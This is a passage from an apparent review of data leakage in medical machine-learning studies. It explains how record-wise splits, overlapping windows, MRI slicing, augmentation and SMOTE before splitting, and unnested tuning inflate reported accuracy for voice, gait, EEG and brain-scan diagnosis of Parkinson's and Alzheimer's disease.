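1. They kept all of a person's recordings on one side of the split. (They call the problem this solves "digital fingerprinting".)
2. They discarded recordings until patients and controls had equally many, so that a model could no longer score well by favouring the larger group.
3. They paired each patient with a control of the same sex and about the same age, so that a model could no longer score well by guessing age or sex from the voice.

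The table gives the average of the three models in ten-fold cross-validation, or with fewer folds where the pairing made ten impossible.

| | Accuracy, 195 recordings | AUROC, 195 recordings | Accuracy, mPower | AUROC, mPower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged data | 94% | 0.97 | 73% | 0.79 |
| People kept apart | 76% | 0.67 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Groups also equal in size | 66% | 0.69 | 66% | 0.71 |
| Age and sex also matched | 64% | 0.69 | 54% | 0.56 |

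On the small dataset, the three corrections together lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points. Keeping each person's recordings in either the training or the test set accounts for 18 points, and making the groups equal in size for about ten more. AUROC fell only at the first of these steps. Equalising the groups left it almost unchanged because it doesn't rise when a model favours the larger group. The drop in accuracy from 76 to 66 percent mostly reflects a change in the baseline, because always answering "Parkinson's" was right 75 percent of the time before the groups were equalised and 50 percent after. Measured by AUROC, nearly all the inflation on the 195 recordings came from the model recognising individual people. The corrected AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69 agrees with the 0.693 that Datta and Miranda Soberanis found with a different model.

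In the mPower data, performance fell less when each person's recordings were kept in either the training set or the test set. Most of the drop came from matching patients and healthy volunteers by age and sex, because the volunteers were much younger.

The corrections also left less data to train on, which could have lowered the scores by itself. To check, Ge and colleagues discarded the same number of recordings at random without correcting anything. Accuracy fell by only about 5 points on the small dataset and 1 point on mPower.

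They also argue that these flaws make the models themselves worse, since a network that can lower its loss by recognising speakers is less likely to learn signs of the disease. To test this, they set aside 100 people from the two datasets combined, ten of them patients, with one recording each. Average accuracy was 45 percent for models trained on the uncorrected data and 55 percent for those trained on the corrected data. This is weak support for their argument, because the AUROC was 0.68 before the corrections and 0.67 after, so the models had not become better at ranking patients above controls. Training on equally many patients and controls probably just made them answer "Parkinson's" less often, which alone raises accuracy in a group where 90 of 100 people are healthy. A program that always answered "healthy" would have been 90 percent accurate.

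Tougui and colleagues had used data from the same smartphone study in 2021. They matched patients and controls by age and sex from the start and kept only two recordings of each person. Their support vector machine was roughly 54 percent accurate on people who were not in its training data, similar to the three models of Ge and colleagues.

Tougui and colleagues also tried setting aside their final test data by record. The record-wise cross-validation scores agreed with the final test to within about 2 points. If a researcher had done only this, the final test would have seemed to confirm the cross-validation score, although both figures were too high for the same reason.

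### Results of 2024 and 2025 with the speakers kept apart

Some recent studies of the 195 recordings do split them by subject. Omodunbi, Olawade and colleagues (2025), in *Stacked Ensemble Learning for Classification of Parkinson's Disease Using Telemonitoring Vocal Features*, trained a combination of four classifiers on 22 people and tested it on the other nine. It correctly labelled 84.7 percent of their recordings and, by majority vote, seven of the nine people (77.8 percent).

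Seven of those nine people had Parkinson's disease, so a model that always answered "Parkinson's" would also have been right for 77.8 percent of them. The combined model correctly classified six of the seven patients and one of the two controls. With nine people, the 95 percent interval for its accuracy is 40 to 97 percent. One of the four classifiers, a support vector machine, labelled 76.3 percent of the recordings correctly, which is also the percentage of recordings that came from patients.

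The study also shows how easily a leak can return. To balance the groups, the researchers added artificial recordings, made by interpolating between real ones. According to the text, they did this only in the training data, after the split, which is the correct procedure. But the algorithm printed in the paper balances the data before splitting it. Anyone who followed it could end up with training recordings partly made from test recordings.

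In 2025, Lobo, Felix and colleagues, in *Redução do Viés Intra-Sujeito na Classificação da Doença de Parkinson pela Voz*, used recordings from Istanbul of 188 patients and 64 healthy people, each of whom had held a vowel three times. They selected features inside nested cross-validation and kept each person's recordings together when splitting the data. Their best model, a form of gradient boosting, had an accuracy of 84.8 percent and a balanced accuracy of 75.5 percent. It recognised 94 percent of the patients' recordings but only 57 percent of the controls'. When they split the data without regard to who had made each recording, the best figures rose to 91.1 percent for accuracy and 84.5 percent for balanced accuracy.

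Lobo and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by da Silva and colleagues on the 195 recordings, with similar results. When each person's recordings stayed together, the best accuracy fell from 92.3 percent to 83.3 percent, with a specificity of only 52 percent.

*Optimizing Parkinson's Disease Prediction* (2025) tested 12 kinds of model on the Istanbul recordings, with 176 people for training and 76 for testing in each of ten random splits. The researchers had noticed that a person's three recordings usually formed a cluster, so they kept them together and combined the three predictions into one diagnosis per person. The best of 48 combinations of model and method had an accuracy of 88 percent, an AUROC of 0.907, a sensitivity of 94 percent and a specificity of 70 percent. Choosing the best of so many probably makes the result a little too high. Sex may also contribute, since 57 percent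 of the patients but only 36 percent of the controls are men. Calling every man a patient and every woman healthy would give a balanced accuracy of about 60 percent, compared with 82 percent for this model.

Zhang and colleagues list a deep learning network that scored 83.3 percent on 252 people when its developers held out one person at a time. They also list a study of 100 other people that used features from a deep network and reported 99 percent or more in five-fold cross-validation. The datasets differ, so the comparison can only suggest that the validation method affects the score.

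How much accuracy a model gains from a record-wise split also depends on the type of model. *Analyzing the Impact of Voice Data Replication on Machine Learning Models* (Chagas, Lobo and colleagues, 2024) compared five simple classifiers on three recordings from each of 40 patients and 40 controls. Because the two groups are the same size, guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

| Classifier | Accuracy, record-wise | Accuracy, subject-wise |
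|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 82.5% | 72.1% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 76.3% | 66.7% |
| Decision tree | 71.7% | 66.7% |
| Support vector machine | 74.6% | 70.0% |
| Naive Bayes | 83.3% | 82.9% |

The nearest-neighbour classifier, which can match a recording directly to the same person's other recordings, lost 10 points. Naive Bayes lost almost nothing. It describes each group by the average and spread of each feature separately, so it can store very little about how an individual sounds. Simplicity alone doesn't explain the difference, because linear discriminant analysis, which draws a single flat boundary between the groups, lost nearly 10 points. It accounts for how the 27 features vary together, so it has to estimate many more quantities from about 64 training subjects and can fit more chance patterns.

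Keeping all of a speaker's recordings in the same fold does not prevent leaks through feature selection or tuning. *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (2026) diagnoses speakers from ordinary speech instead of single vowels. It repeats every fitted step inside each training fold, including choosing the diagnostic threshold. It also rescales the features separately for men and women and for broad age groups, to make it harder for the model to use age or sex.

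### Walking and wearable sensors

Researchers who study movement usually cut a long recording into short, often overlapping windows, which adds another source of leakage. If each window lasts 2.5 seconds and starts half a second after the previous one, neighboring windows share 80 percent of their measurements. If researchers shuffle the windows before splitting them into training and test sets, many test windows will have near-copies in the training data.

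Leakage is a serious problem in research on freezing of gait, in which a patient who is trying to walk suddenly cannot take a step. A detector labels each window of a recording as freezing or not. The same patient has windows of both kinds, so recognising the patient doesn't reveal the label, as it would in a diagnosis. But a freeze often lasts several seconds, so neighbouring windows usually have the same label, and the model can copy it from a training window to a neighbouring test window. *WaveFoG* (2026) calls the reliance on shuffled or within-subject splits a persistent weakness of this field. Its own detector uses 2.5-second windows from a public competition dataset with about 185 people, enough for subject-wise cross-validation.

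The smartphone experiment by Saeb and colleagues is still the best measurement of this effect in movement data. The error rate in its record-wise test was less than a third of the rate in its subject-wise test.

*Time-Series at the Edge* (2025) uses both kinds of test on data from people with Parkinson's disease. The researchers used acceleration sensors on the chest, thighs and forearms and trained small networks to tell walking from other activities. One test split the windows at random, with 60 percent for training, 20 percent for validation and 20 percent for testing. The other held out one person at a time from a group of 16 patients. A random split gives the network two advantages at once, because it has trained on near-copies of the test windows and on other walking by the same person.

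*Deep Learning-Based Estimation of Ground Reaction Forces in Parkinsonian Gait* (2026) reports within-subject and between-subject tests of a network that estimates the force between foot and ground from wearable sensors. For the within-subject test, the researchers assigned whole walks to training or testing before cutting them into windows, so no test window overlapped with a training window. For the between-subject test, they first divided the people between training and testing. The network's remaining advantage in the within-subject test comes from having trained on other walks by the same people, which is legitimate if the network will be calibrated for each wearer.

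In diagnosis studies, too, it matters whether the people are split before their recordings are cut into windows. *Is Self-Pretraining really useful to improve diagnosis in medical Time Series?* (2026) splits the people first. It uses a public dataset of 93 patients and 73 controls who walked with eight force sensors under each foot. Controls are 44 percent of the people but, according to the paper, 69 percent of the windows. Accuracy over windows can therefore have a very different baseline from accuracy over people, and readers need to know which one a study reports.

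A gait model can still score highly when each person's recordings are kept entirely in either the training or the test set. Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026), in *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, tested 65 patients and 68 controls on a pressure-sensitive walkway and used nested cross-validation with this separation. The AUROC was 0.882 overall but 0.668 (interval 0.477 to 0.836) within the only clinic that had tested both patients and controls, so much of the higher score may come from differences between clinics.

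### How much of the signal survives

One way to compare these experiments is to calculate how much of a model's advantage over guessing remains after a subject-wise split. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so a model that falls from 0.892 to 0.693 keeps about half of its advantage (0.193 of 0.392).

| Data and model | Measure | Share of the advantage that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 195 recordings, three published models | AUROC | 36% |
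| 195 recordings, elastic net | AUROC | 49% |
| 80 people, nearest neighbours | Accuracy | 68% |
| 252 people, gradient boosting | Balanced accuracy | 74% |
| mPower, three published models | AUROC | 76% |
| 80 people, naive Bayes | Accuracy | 99% |
| Severity in 42 patients, elastic net | *R*² | None |

Among the diagnostic models, the losses are largest on the dataset of 195 recordings, which has the fewest speakers. This pattern would be expected from identity confounding, but the datasets also differ in equipment, features and models.

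The best evidence that the voice contains a usable sign of the disease comes from the larger groups. Naive Bayes was 83 percent accurate on 80 people, half of them healthy. Counting each person once, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so luck is an unlikely explanation even for the best of five classifiers. Most of the published voice results therefore exaggerate a real effect. The severity model is an exception, because it had no skill in new patients. The smartphone recordings are a borderline case. About three quarters of the advantage remained after the subject-wise split, but only about a fifth remained after Ge and colleagues also matched age and sex. Part of the reason may be that people recorded themselves on their own phones, often in noisy rooms, which could hide a difference that a good microphone would pick up.

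## Cutting one EEG recording or brain scan into many samples

In most of the voice studies, each person made several recordings, but an EEG or brain scan is usually a single examination that researchers cut into many samples. Five minutes of EEG gives 150 two-second segments, and a head scan gives more than a hundred two-dimensional slices. Using slices also allows researchers to adapt a network already trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs to brain images.

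Cutting does no harm as long as the split is subject-wise.

### How similar the pieces are

A person's skull, resting brain rhythms and electrode positions hardly change during a five-minute recording. If researchers randomly split the 150 segments from each recording into ten folds, the training data contain about 135 segments from every person in the test data. About 99 percent of test segments also have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data.

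Some EEG studies create more samples by treating the signal from each electrode as a separate sample. Brookshire and colleagues point out that activity from one source in the brain reaches many electrodes. The training and test data can therefore contain the same brain activity, recorded at the same instant by electrodes a few centimetres apart.

Neighbouring slices of a scan are often about a millimetre apart. *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification* (2026) notes that slices from one patient can share anatomy, lesion shape and scanner characteristics even when no two images are identical.

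Deenadayalan, Shantharajah and Ramu (2026), in *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention*, measured the similarity in a public collection of 6,400 slices that many researchers use to classify the stages of dementia. They shrank each slice to 32 by 32 pixels and compared every test slice with every training slice, using the cosine similarity

Σ *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ / (√Σ *a*ᵢ² × √Σ *b*ᵢ²)

where *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are the brightness of pixel *i* in the two images. The result is 1 if the images are identical apart from overall brightness. For 91 percent of the 960 test slices, at least one training slice had a similarity of 0.99 or more, and every test slice had a match of at least 0.95. None reached 0.999, so a search for identical files would have found nothing.

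The study doesn't compare these numbers with the similarity between slices from different people, which may also be high because brightness is never negative and every image shows a brain on a dark background. The collection has no subject IDs, so it's impossible to check how many of the matches came from the same person or to split the data by subject. Deenadayalan and colleagues therefore describe their own network's 95.9 percent accuracy as an upper bound.

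### Alzheimer's disease and seizures in EEG

Brookshire and colleagues ran two experiments to measure how much a random split of EEG segments inflates accuracy. They used network designs from published studies without tuning them and trained for a fixed 70 passes through the data, so choosing settings or a stopping point on the test data can't explain the results.

The Alzheimer's experiment used recordings from a memory clinic in California. The 49 patients had dementia due to Alzheimer's disease. The 49 comparison subjects had complained of memory problems but had no measurable impairment. Each person had rested with open eyes for five minutes while 19 electrodes recorded their EEG. The researchers cut these recordings into two-second segments.

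The seizure experiment used a public dataset of 14 people with epilepsy, who had 47 seizures in about 128 hours of EEG. The network classified 1.5-second segments as seizure or non-seizure. For each patient, the researchers used equal amounts of seizure and non-seizure EEG, about 47 minutes of each across all patients.

| | Accuracy, record-wise (95 percent interval) | Accuracy, subject-wise (95 percent interval) |
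|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, 98 people | 99.8% (99.1–100.0) | 53.0% (43.1–64.8) |
| Seizures, 14 people | 79.1% (78.8–79.4) | 65.1% (61.3–69.1) |

Guessing would be 50 percent accurate in both experiments. Nearly all of the network's apparent ability to detect Alzheimer's disease disappeared with the subject-wise split. It didn't reliably beat guessing, even though the patients with dementia were ten years older on average than the comparison subjects and a network could have beaten guessing just by detecting signs of age.

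The experiment shows that a network can classify 99.8 percent of segments correctly and still be almost useless for new patients. The 53 percent result is not evidence that EEG contains no sign of Alzheimer's disease, because its interval extends to almost 65 percent and the researchers tried only one design, which others had developed for Parkinson's disease.

The gap was smaller for seizures because, as with freezing of gait, recognising the patient didn't reveal the label. Every patient contributed equal amounts of EEG with and without seizures, so a network that could only identify the patient would be right half the time.

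The remaining 14 points probably have two causes, both of which Brookshire and colleagues mention. Seizures look different in different people, and with a record-wise split the network had already trained on the test patient's kind of seizure. It had also trained on other parts of the same seizure, because the average seizure lasted about a minute, or 40 segments, and a random split scatters these across the training and test data. Keeping each seizure whole but allowing other seizures from the same patient in the training data could separate the two causes, but the researchers didn't try this.

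For the same reason, 79.1 percent is probably too high even for a detector that a doctor calibrates for one patient. Such a detector has to recognise the patient's next seizure rather than seconds held out from an earlier one.

### Five ways of testing the same networks

Brookshire and colleagues used one network per task, so their results might have applied only to those designs. In *The role of data partitioning*, Del Pup, Zanola and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100,000 models to compare four network designs on three tasks.

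- The Parkinson's task was to distinguish 40 patients, who had stopped taking their medication for at least 12 hours, from 41 healthy people. The data came from two public datasets, each with about as many patients as controls, so recognising the dataset would not have revealed the diagnosis.
- The Alzheimer's task had three groups: 36 people with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 healthy people.
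- The movement task was to tell whether a healthy person was clenching the left or right fist, or only imagining it. All 106 people did all four.

The researchers cut the EEG for the two disease tasks into four-second windows, which gave 8,608 records for Parkinson's disease and 17,252 for Alzheimer's. The smallest network, EEGNet, had about 2,100 weights, and the largest, T-ResNet, had more than a million.

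They tested each design with record-wise ten-fold cross-validation, subject-wise ten-fold cross-validation, and leave-one-subject-out cross-validation, which holds out one person at a time. They then repeated the two subject-wise methods in nested form. Nesting mattered because they stopped training when the validation loss had not improved for 15 passes, and kept the weights from the best pass. Without nesting, they used the same people's data to decide when to stop and to measure the final score.

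The table shows the median F1 score across the folds. A group's F1 score combines the share of its records that the network labels correctly with the share of records it assigns to that group that belong there. A perfect score is 1.

| Network | Parkinson's: record-wise | Subject-wise | Nested | Alzheimer's: record-wise | Subject-wise | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowConvNet | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
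| EEGNet | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| DeepConvNet | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| T-ResNet | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

With a record-wise split, three of the four networks looked almost perfect on both diseases, and those scores did not show that DeepConvNet would be much worse than ShallowConvNet at recognising Parkinson's disease in new people. In the movement task, the record-wise score was at most 0.10 higher than the subject-wise score. As with the seizures, everyone's data included every label, so recognising the person did not help a network predict the label.

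T-ResNet had by far the most weights but the lowest record-wise scores on both diseases, so the number of weights alone doesn't determine how much leakage raises a network's scores.

Unlike the Alzheimer's experiment by Brookshire and colleagues, this study found a useful signal in new people, although the perfect record-wise scores exaggerated how well it distinguished the groups. In the nested test for Parkinson's disease, ShallowConvNet had a median balanced accuracy of 77 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In the Alzheimer's task, which had three groups, it reached 57 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

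### Stopping on the person being tested

Nesting made a much larger difference when the researchers held out one person at a time. The next table gives the median accuracy across all people, where a person's accuracy is the percentage of their windows that the network classified correctly. The nested figures are calculated from the percentage changes that Del Pup and colleagues report.

| Network | Parkinson's, not nested | Parkinson's, nested | Alzheimer's, not nested | Alzheimer's, nested |
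|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShallowConvNet | 99% | 88% | 88% | 63% |
| EEGNet | 98% | 77% | 94% | 60% |
| DeepConvNet | 100% | 82% | 91% | 52% |
| T-ResNet | 91% | 70% | 74% | 45% |

DeepConvNet's balanced accuracy on Parkinson's disease was about 53 percent in the ten-fold test but a median of 100 percent in the leave-one-subject-out test. Both tests were subject-wise, and neither was nested. The difference is probably because a single held-out person has only one diagnosis. During training, the network's answers for that person may lean towards "Parkinson's" after one pass and "healthy" after another. Keeping the weights with the lowest loss on that person then selects a pass that happened to lean the right way. In a fold of eight people with both diagnoses, a pass that leans the right way for one person often leans the wrong way for another.

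The median also makes the results look better than an average would. If a network labelled nearly all samples correctly for 60 percent of people and nearly all wrongly for the rest, the median accuracy would still be close to 100 percent.

For some test subjects, the nested accuracy ranged from nearly 0 to nearly 100 percent, depending only on which other person the researchers had set aside to decide when to stop training. Del Pup and colleagues calculated that if someone picked the most favourable of these validation subjects for each test subject, DeepConvNet's median accuracy would be 100 percent for Parkinson's disease and 99 percent for Alzheimer's. A separate validation set therefore does not prevent inflated accuracy if researchers choose it after seeing the test results.

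The results also depended on the random seed. In the subject-wise ten-fold test for Parkinson's disease, DeepConvNet's median balanced accuracy ranged from 53 to 74 percent over five seeds, and the main results use the seed that gave 53. Its low scores in the F1 table may therefore be partly due to chance. With the other four seeds, nesting lowered its score by 7 to 10 points. The effect of nesting in ten-fold cross-validation is less certain for Alzheimer's disease, where the nested score was slightly higher than the ordinary one with two of the five seeds.

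To check which estimates were wrong, Del Pup and colleagues set aside another tenth of the people, ran each form of ten-fold cross-validation on the rest, and compared its estimate with the accuracy on the people set aside. The record-wise estimates were much too high for the two diseases. The nested estimates were usually a little closer to that accuracy than the ordinary subject-wise ones, but the errors varied so much that the researchers call this analysis preliminary. Their nested test was also not completely free of selection, because they had chosen the learning rate (how much the weights change at each step) using validation scores from people who probably served as test subjects in other folds.

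Nested cross-validation with one person held out at each level required training about 25,000 models for each of the four designs, so Del Pup and colleagues recommend it only for datasets of up to 20 people. For up to 50 people, they suggest testing on one person at a time but using ten inner folds, and for larger groups, ten folds at both levels. Varoquaux's advice against testing on one person at a time would favour larger test groups in the smaller studies too.

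### Leakage between two stages of training

Keeping the final test subjects separate does not prevent every leak. When a model is trained in two stages, reusing patients from the first stage in the second can mislead researchers during development and make the finished model worse. In *Preventing Data Leakage in EEG-Based Survival Prediction*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this problem in their own work on patients in a coma after cardiac arrest.

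The model was meant to use many hours of EEG to predict whether a patient would wake up. Such recordings are too long for one network to process at once, so the researchers used two. The first converted each five-minute window into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the window. It learned from the patients' known outcomes, with a loss function that pushed the embeddings of survivors and non-survivors apart. The second network, a transformer, took all of a patient's embeddings in order and calculated the probability of survival.

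Suppose both networks train on the same patients. The first partly memorises them, so their embeddings indicate the outcome more clearly than a new patient's EEG would. The second then learns to rely too heavily on the embeddings. If the validation patients' windows also helped to train the first network, the validation score is excellent for the same reason, and researchers get no warning of this over-reliance.

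Zhou and colleagues had data from 1,231 patients and kept 500 for the final test. They trained the first network on 581 patients and used the remaining 150 to validate it. In the correct version, they trained the second network on 90 of those 150 and validated it on the other 60. For comparison, they deliberately trained both networks on windows from the same patients.

The most important measure was sensitivity at 99 percent specificity. A positive result is a prediction of death, so at this specificity the model wrongly predicts death for at most one survivor in 100. The researchers required such a high specificity because a wrong prediction of death might lead doctors to withdraw life support from a patient who would have recovered.

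| | Sensitivity in validation | Sensitivity in 500 new patients |
|---|---|---|
| Patients shared between stages | Above 80% | 32% |
| Patients kept apart | 65% | 62% |

The 500 test patients were new to both versions, so the drop from 62 to 32 percent is a real loss of performance, not just the correction of an inflated score. Cavallo and colleagues found something similar when they used a record-wise split to choose a model's settings and then tested the model on a new child.

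The size of the loss is uncertain. About a quarter of the patients in the dataset survived, so the test group probably included about 125 survivors, and 99 percent specificity allows only one false prediction of death among them. The sensitivity therefore depends heavily on the one or two survivors whose EEG looked worst. The 95 percent interval for the correct version's sensitivity runs from 41 to 69 percent. The paper also gives two different AUROCs for the leaky version in the 500 patients, 0.730 and 0.900, compared with 0.909 for the correct version. If 0.730 is right, the leak damaged the model's whole ranking of patients. If 0.900 is right, it mainly affected the extreme cases.

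Keeping the patients apart left only 90 of the 1,231 patients to train the second network. The correct version's validation score may still have been slightly too high, because its 60 validation patients had already been used to validate the first network. Its AUROC was 0.955 in validation and 0.909 in the final test.

### Slices of brain scans

The best-known experiment on scans is *Effect of data leakage in brain MRI classification* (Yagis, Atnafu and colleagues, 2021). It began with a published network that had distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with up to 96 percent accuracy. The code for that earlier study divided the data slice by slice.

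Yagis and colleagues used the same scans of 100 Alzheimer's patients and 100 controls from OASIS, a public collection. They added scans of 200 people from ADNI, another Alzheimer's collection, and 200 people from the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative (PPMI), half of them recently diagnosed. A hospital in Versilia, Italy, provided scans of 17 people with newly diagnosed Parkinson's disease and 17 controls. To see what happens in a small Alzheimer's study, the researchers also drew ten random samples of 34 people from OASIS.

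From each scan, they kept the eight horizontal slices with the highest entropy, a measure of how varied the shades of grey are. They then trained three networks pretrained on photographs, using nested cross-validation with either a slice-wise or a subject-wise split. Even with only five folds, a slice-wise split means that, on average, between five and six of the seven other slices from a test slice's scan are in the training data.

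The table gives accuracy averaged across the three networks. In every dataset, half of the people were patients.

| Data | Accuracy, slice-wise | Accuracy, subject-wise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, OASIS, 200 people | 97% | 67% | 30 points |
| Alzheimer's, ADNI, 200 people | 96% | 68% | 27 points |
| Alzheimer's, OASIS, samples of 34 people | 99% | 55% | 44 points |
| Parkinson's, PPMI, 200 people | 95% | 48% | 47 points |
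| Parkinson's, Versilia, 34 people | 95% | 49% | 46 points |
| Random labels, OASIS, 200 people | 95% | 51% | 44 points |

Yagis and colleagues put the gain from slice-wise splitting at 29 to 55 points across the four original datasets. The 55 points come from one network on the Versilia scans, where the average over all three networks is 46. Later articles sometimes quote single results too. A 2025 review, *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, gives 94 and 66 percent, which are the scores of one network on OASIS.

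For the last row, the researchers gave each of the 200 people in OASIS a random label, the same for all eight of that person's slices. The scans contained no information about a new person's label, so the subject-wise accuracy was close to 50 percent, as expected. With the slice-wise split, the networks were still 94 to 96 percent accurate. They could only have done this by recognising slices from people in the training data.

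With the real diagnoses, slice-wise accuracy on the same scans was 97 percent, only two points higher than with the random labels. Slice-wise accuracy can therefore reach the high nineties whether or not the scans contain any sign of the disease. The subject-wise scores did differ between the diseases, because the networks could recognise Alzheimer's disease in new people to some extent but could not recognise early Parkinson's disease.

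Reducing the OASIS data from 200 people to 34 lowered the subject-wise accuracy from 67 to 55 percent but raised the slice-wise accuracy from 97 to 99 percent. Saeb and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their simulated groups. A researcher who looked only at slice-wise scores might conclude that small studies work better.

The networks in this study overfitted heavily, and many classified all their training slices correctly. Yagis and colleagues accept that better methods might have raised the subject-wise scores and narrowed the gap. But they also cite an independent study of 666 people from ADNI, in which Wen and colleagues found a balanced accuracy of 79 percent with a subject-wise split and up to 100 percent with a slice-wise split.

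### Copying and altering images before the split

Researchers often enlarge their training data by adding altered copies of images, such as rotated, mirrored or cropped versions. This is called augmentation, and it can help a network ignore differences that don't matter. But if researchers augment the images before splitting them, versions of one original can end up in both the training and the test data. Yagis and colleagues call this a "late split" but did not measure its effect.

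The leak can occur even when each person has only one image. Suppose researchers make three altered copies of every photograph and then hold out a random tenth of the enlarged collection for testing. About 999 in 1,000 test images will have at least one other version of the same photograph in the training data, and the network can match them to it.

*Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) lists published results for photographs of the back of the eye. One group expanded 5,318 photographs to 21,272 before splitting them and reported an accuracy of 96.1 percent. Another selected 1,841 images, split them before augmenting, and reported 86.1 percent. The groups used different images and methods, so the ten-point difference does not show how much leakage affected accuracy.

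Readers can sometimes notice the problem from a study's image counts. A third study in the same list reports augmenting only the training data, but its test set had 1,624 images, a tenth of the 16,242 in the augmented collection. The test set therefore seems to have included altered copies.

Exact or near-exact duplicates have the same effect, and a dataset can contain them before anyone augments it. *Inflation of test accuracy due to data leakage in deep learning-based classification* compared two versions of a public collection of retinal scans, one in which 92 percent of the test data overlapped with the training data and one with no overlap. Networks scored higher on the version with the overlap.

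Oversampling, which Omodunbi and colleagues used to balance their voice data, is a related method. The simplest form repeats records from the smaller group. A popular alternative called SMOTE creates artificial records between two similar real ones:

*x*_new = *x*₁ + λ(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are real records from the same group and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.1, for instance, the new record is nine parts *x*₁ and one part *x*₂. Should it land in the test data while *x*₁ is in the training data, the network has already trained on something very close to it.

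The 6,400 dementia slices that Deenadayalan and colleagues examined are a natural candidate for this method, because only 64 show moderate dementia and 3,200 show none. The ADD-Net study, named after the network it introduced, doubled the collection to 12,800 images with a version of SMOTE and split it afterwards. It reported 98.6 percent accuracy, compared with 66.1 percent without the artificial images.

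The evidence doesn't support attributing the whole 32-point difference to leakage. Adeyemi (2026), in *ADD-Net+*, also added artificial images before the split and reached only 64.0 percent, so the leak doesn't guarantee a high score. Adeyemi did not have all of the original settings, however, so this result doesn't explain the original 98.6 percent. The two original scores also come from different kinds of test data. If the 12,800 images were evenly divided among the four stages, about 98 percent of those showing moderate dementia were artificial.

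Leakage from artificial records also occurs in non-image data. According to *Class-Dependent Hybrid Data Augmentation for Multiclass Migraine Classification under Severe Class Imbalance* (2026), an earlier study of migraine types applied SMOTE, which generates artificial records, to all its data before splitting it. Performance dropped substantially when the artificial records were confined to the training folds.

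The remedy is to treat each original recording or scan and everything made from it as one unit. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends removing duplicates first, then grouping each source record with its derivatives, and only then splitting the data. All originals from the same person also have to stay together.

Some recent studies do only part of this. *Progression-Aware and Explainable CNN–Transformer Framework for Multiclass Alzheimer’s Disease Staging Using MRI*, from February 2026, calls its test leakage-free because the researchers split the data before augmenting them. This keeps altered versions of one slice together, but the researchers treated slices as independent, so different slices from the same person could still be on both sides of the split. Adeyemi's own network, with an accuracy of 89.7 percent, has the same limitation, which Adeyemi acknowledges. In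 a paper on brain scans, "leakage-free" may therefore mean only that altered copies of a slice stayed on the same side of the split as the original.

### Functional MRI of 40 people

Functional MRI produces even more near-copies than an ordinary scan because it records the whole brain every few seconds. In March 2026, Rahman published an experiment with such scans from 20 healthy people and 20 people in the prodromal phase of Parkinson's disease, which comes before the movement symptoms that lead to a diagnosis. Most of the prodromal group had a sleep disorder that makes people act out their dreams and often precedes the disease.

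Rahman cut every volume in each person's scan into horizontal slices, so the data contained the same slice of the same brain at many moments. Rahman used no augmentation and trained four networks, pretrained on photographs, to label the slices. A fifth model averaged the outputs of two of them.

All five models had a test accuracy of about 99 percent or more when the slices were split at random, but they scored much lower when the slices were split by subject, which left only four people for testing.

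| Model | Validation accuracy, four people | Test accuracy, four other people |
|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 75% | 58% |
| Inception V3 | 79% | 63% |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 82% | 63% |
| MobileNet V1 | 84% | 67% |
| Average of the last two | 78% | 63% |

These are percentages of slices. If the four test subjects contributed about the same number of slices, each accounts for 25 points, so MobileNet's four-point lead over Inception-ResNet could come from about a sixth of one person's slices. The validation scores were 14 to 19 points higher than the test scores. Rahman used the validation subjects to decide when to stop training, which would raise the validation scores, but with four people in each set, the difference could also be due to chance.

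Rahman repeated the subject-wise split several times to see how much accuracy depended on which people were in each set. MobileNet's accuracy ranged from the high 50s to 81 percent, with an average in the mid-60s. On the split where MobileNet scored 81 percent, Inception-ResNet reached 75 percent. Rahman presents this split only as an optimistic upper limit, because it was chosen for its high test score.

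Rahman concludes that smaller networks such as MobileNet are more reliable when there are few subjects. MobileNet had the best average over the repeated splits, and ShallowConvNet's results in the study by Del Pup and colleagues lend some support to this conclusion. But Rahman did not run a full cross-validation or calculate confidence intervals, and 40 people are too few to rank networks that differ by a few points. The sample is still large enough to show that the 99 percent accuracy came from the split, since every model lost at least 30 points when tested on new subjects.

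## What separating subjects leaves uncorrected

When Rahman tested the networks on new people, anything the networks had learned about individual brains no longer helped. But a subject-wise split does not protect against a misleading cue that new patients share with the old ones. Suppose a hospital records all its patients in a room with a faint electrical hum and all its controls in a quiet room. A network that detects the hum will correctly label a new patient, because that patient was recorded in the same room as the others.

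The hum is a confounder because it differs between patients and controls for reasons other than the disease and leaves a trace in the recordings. If the patients were poorer than the controls but nothing in an EEG reflected income, income could not affect the score. Typical confounders are age, sex, clinic, device, room and recording date. As Little warned, subject-wise splits do not remove them.

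Nested cross-validation doesn't remove them either, nor does a larger study. With more subjects, the network learns to detect the hum more reliably, and the confidence interval narrows around a score that is too high.

In August 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* described G-AUDIT, a method from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration for finding such problems before anyone trains a model. The U and D in its name stand for utility, which is how much an attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how easily a model can read the attribute from the data. In a set of medical images, the riskiest attributes were image height, image width and year of collection. In a set of health records, the doctor's specialty was riskier than the patient's sex or race for several tasks. Researchers who match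 their groups only by age and sex may therefore miss the most important differences.

### Age and sex in smartphone recordings

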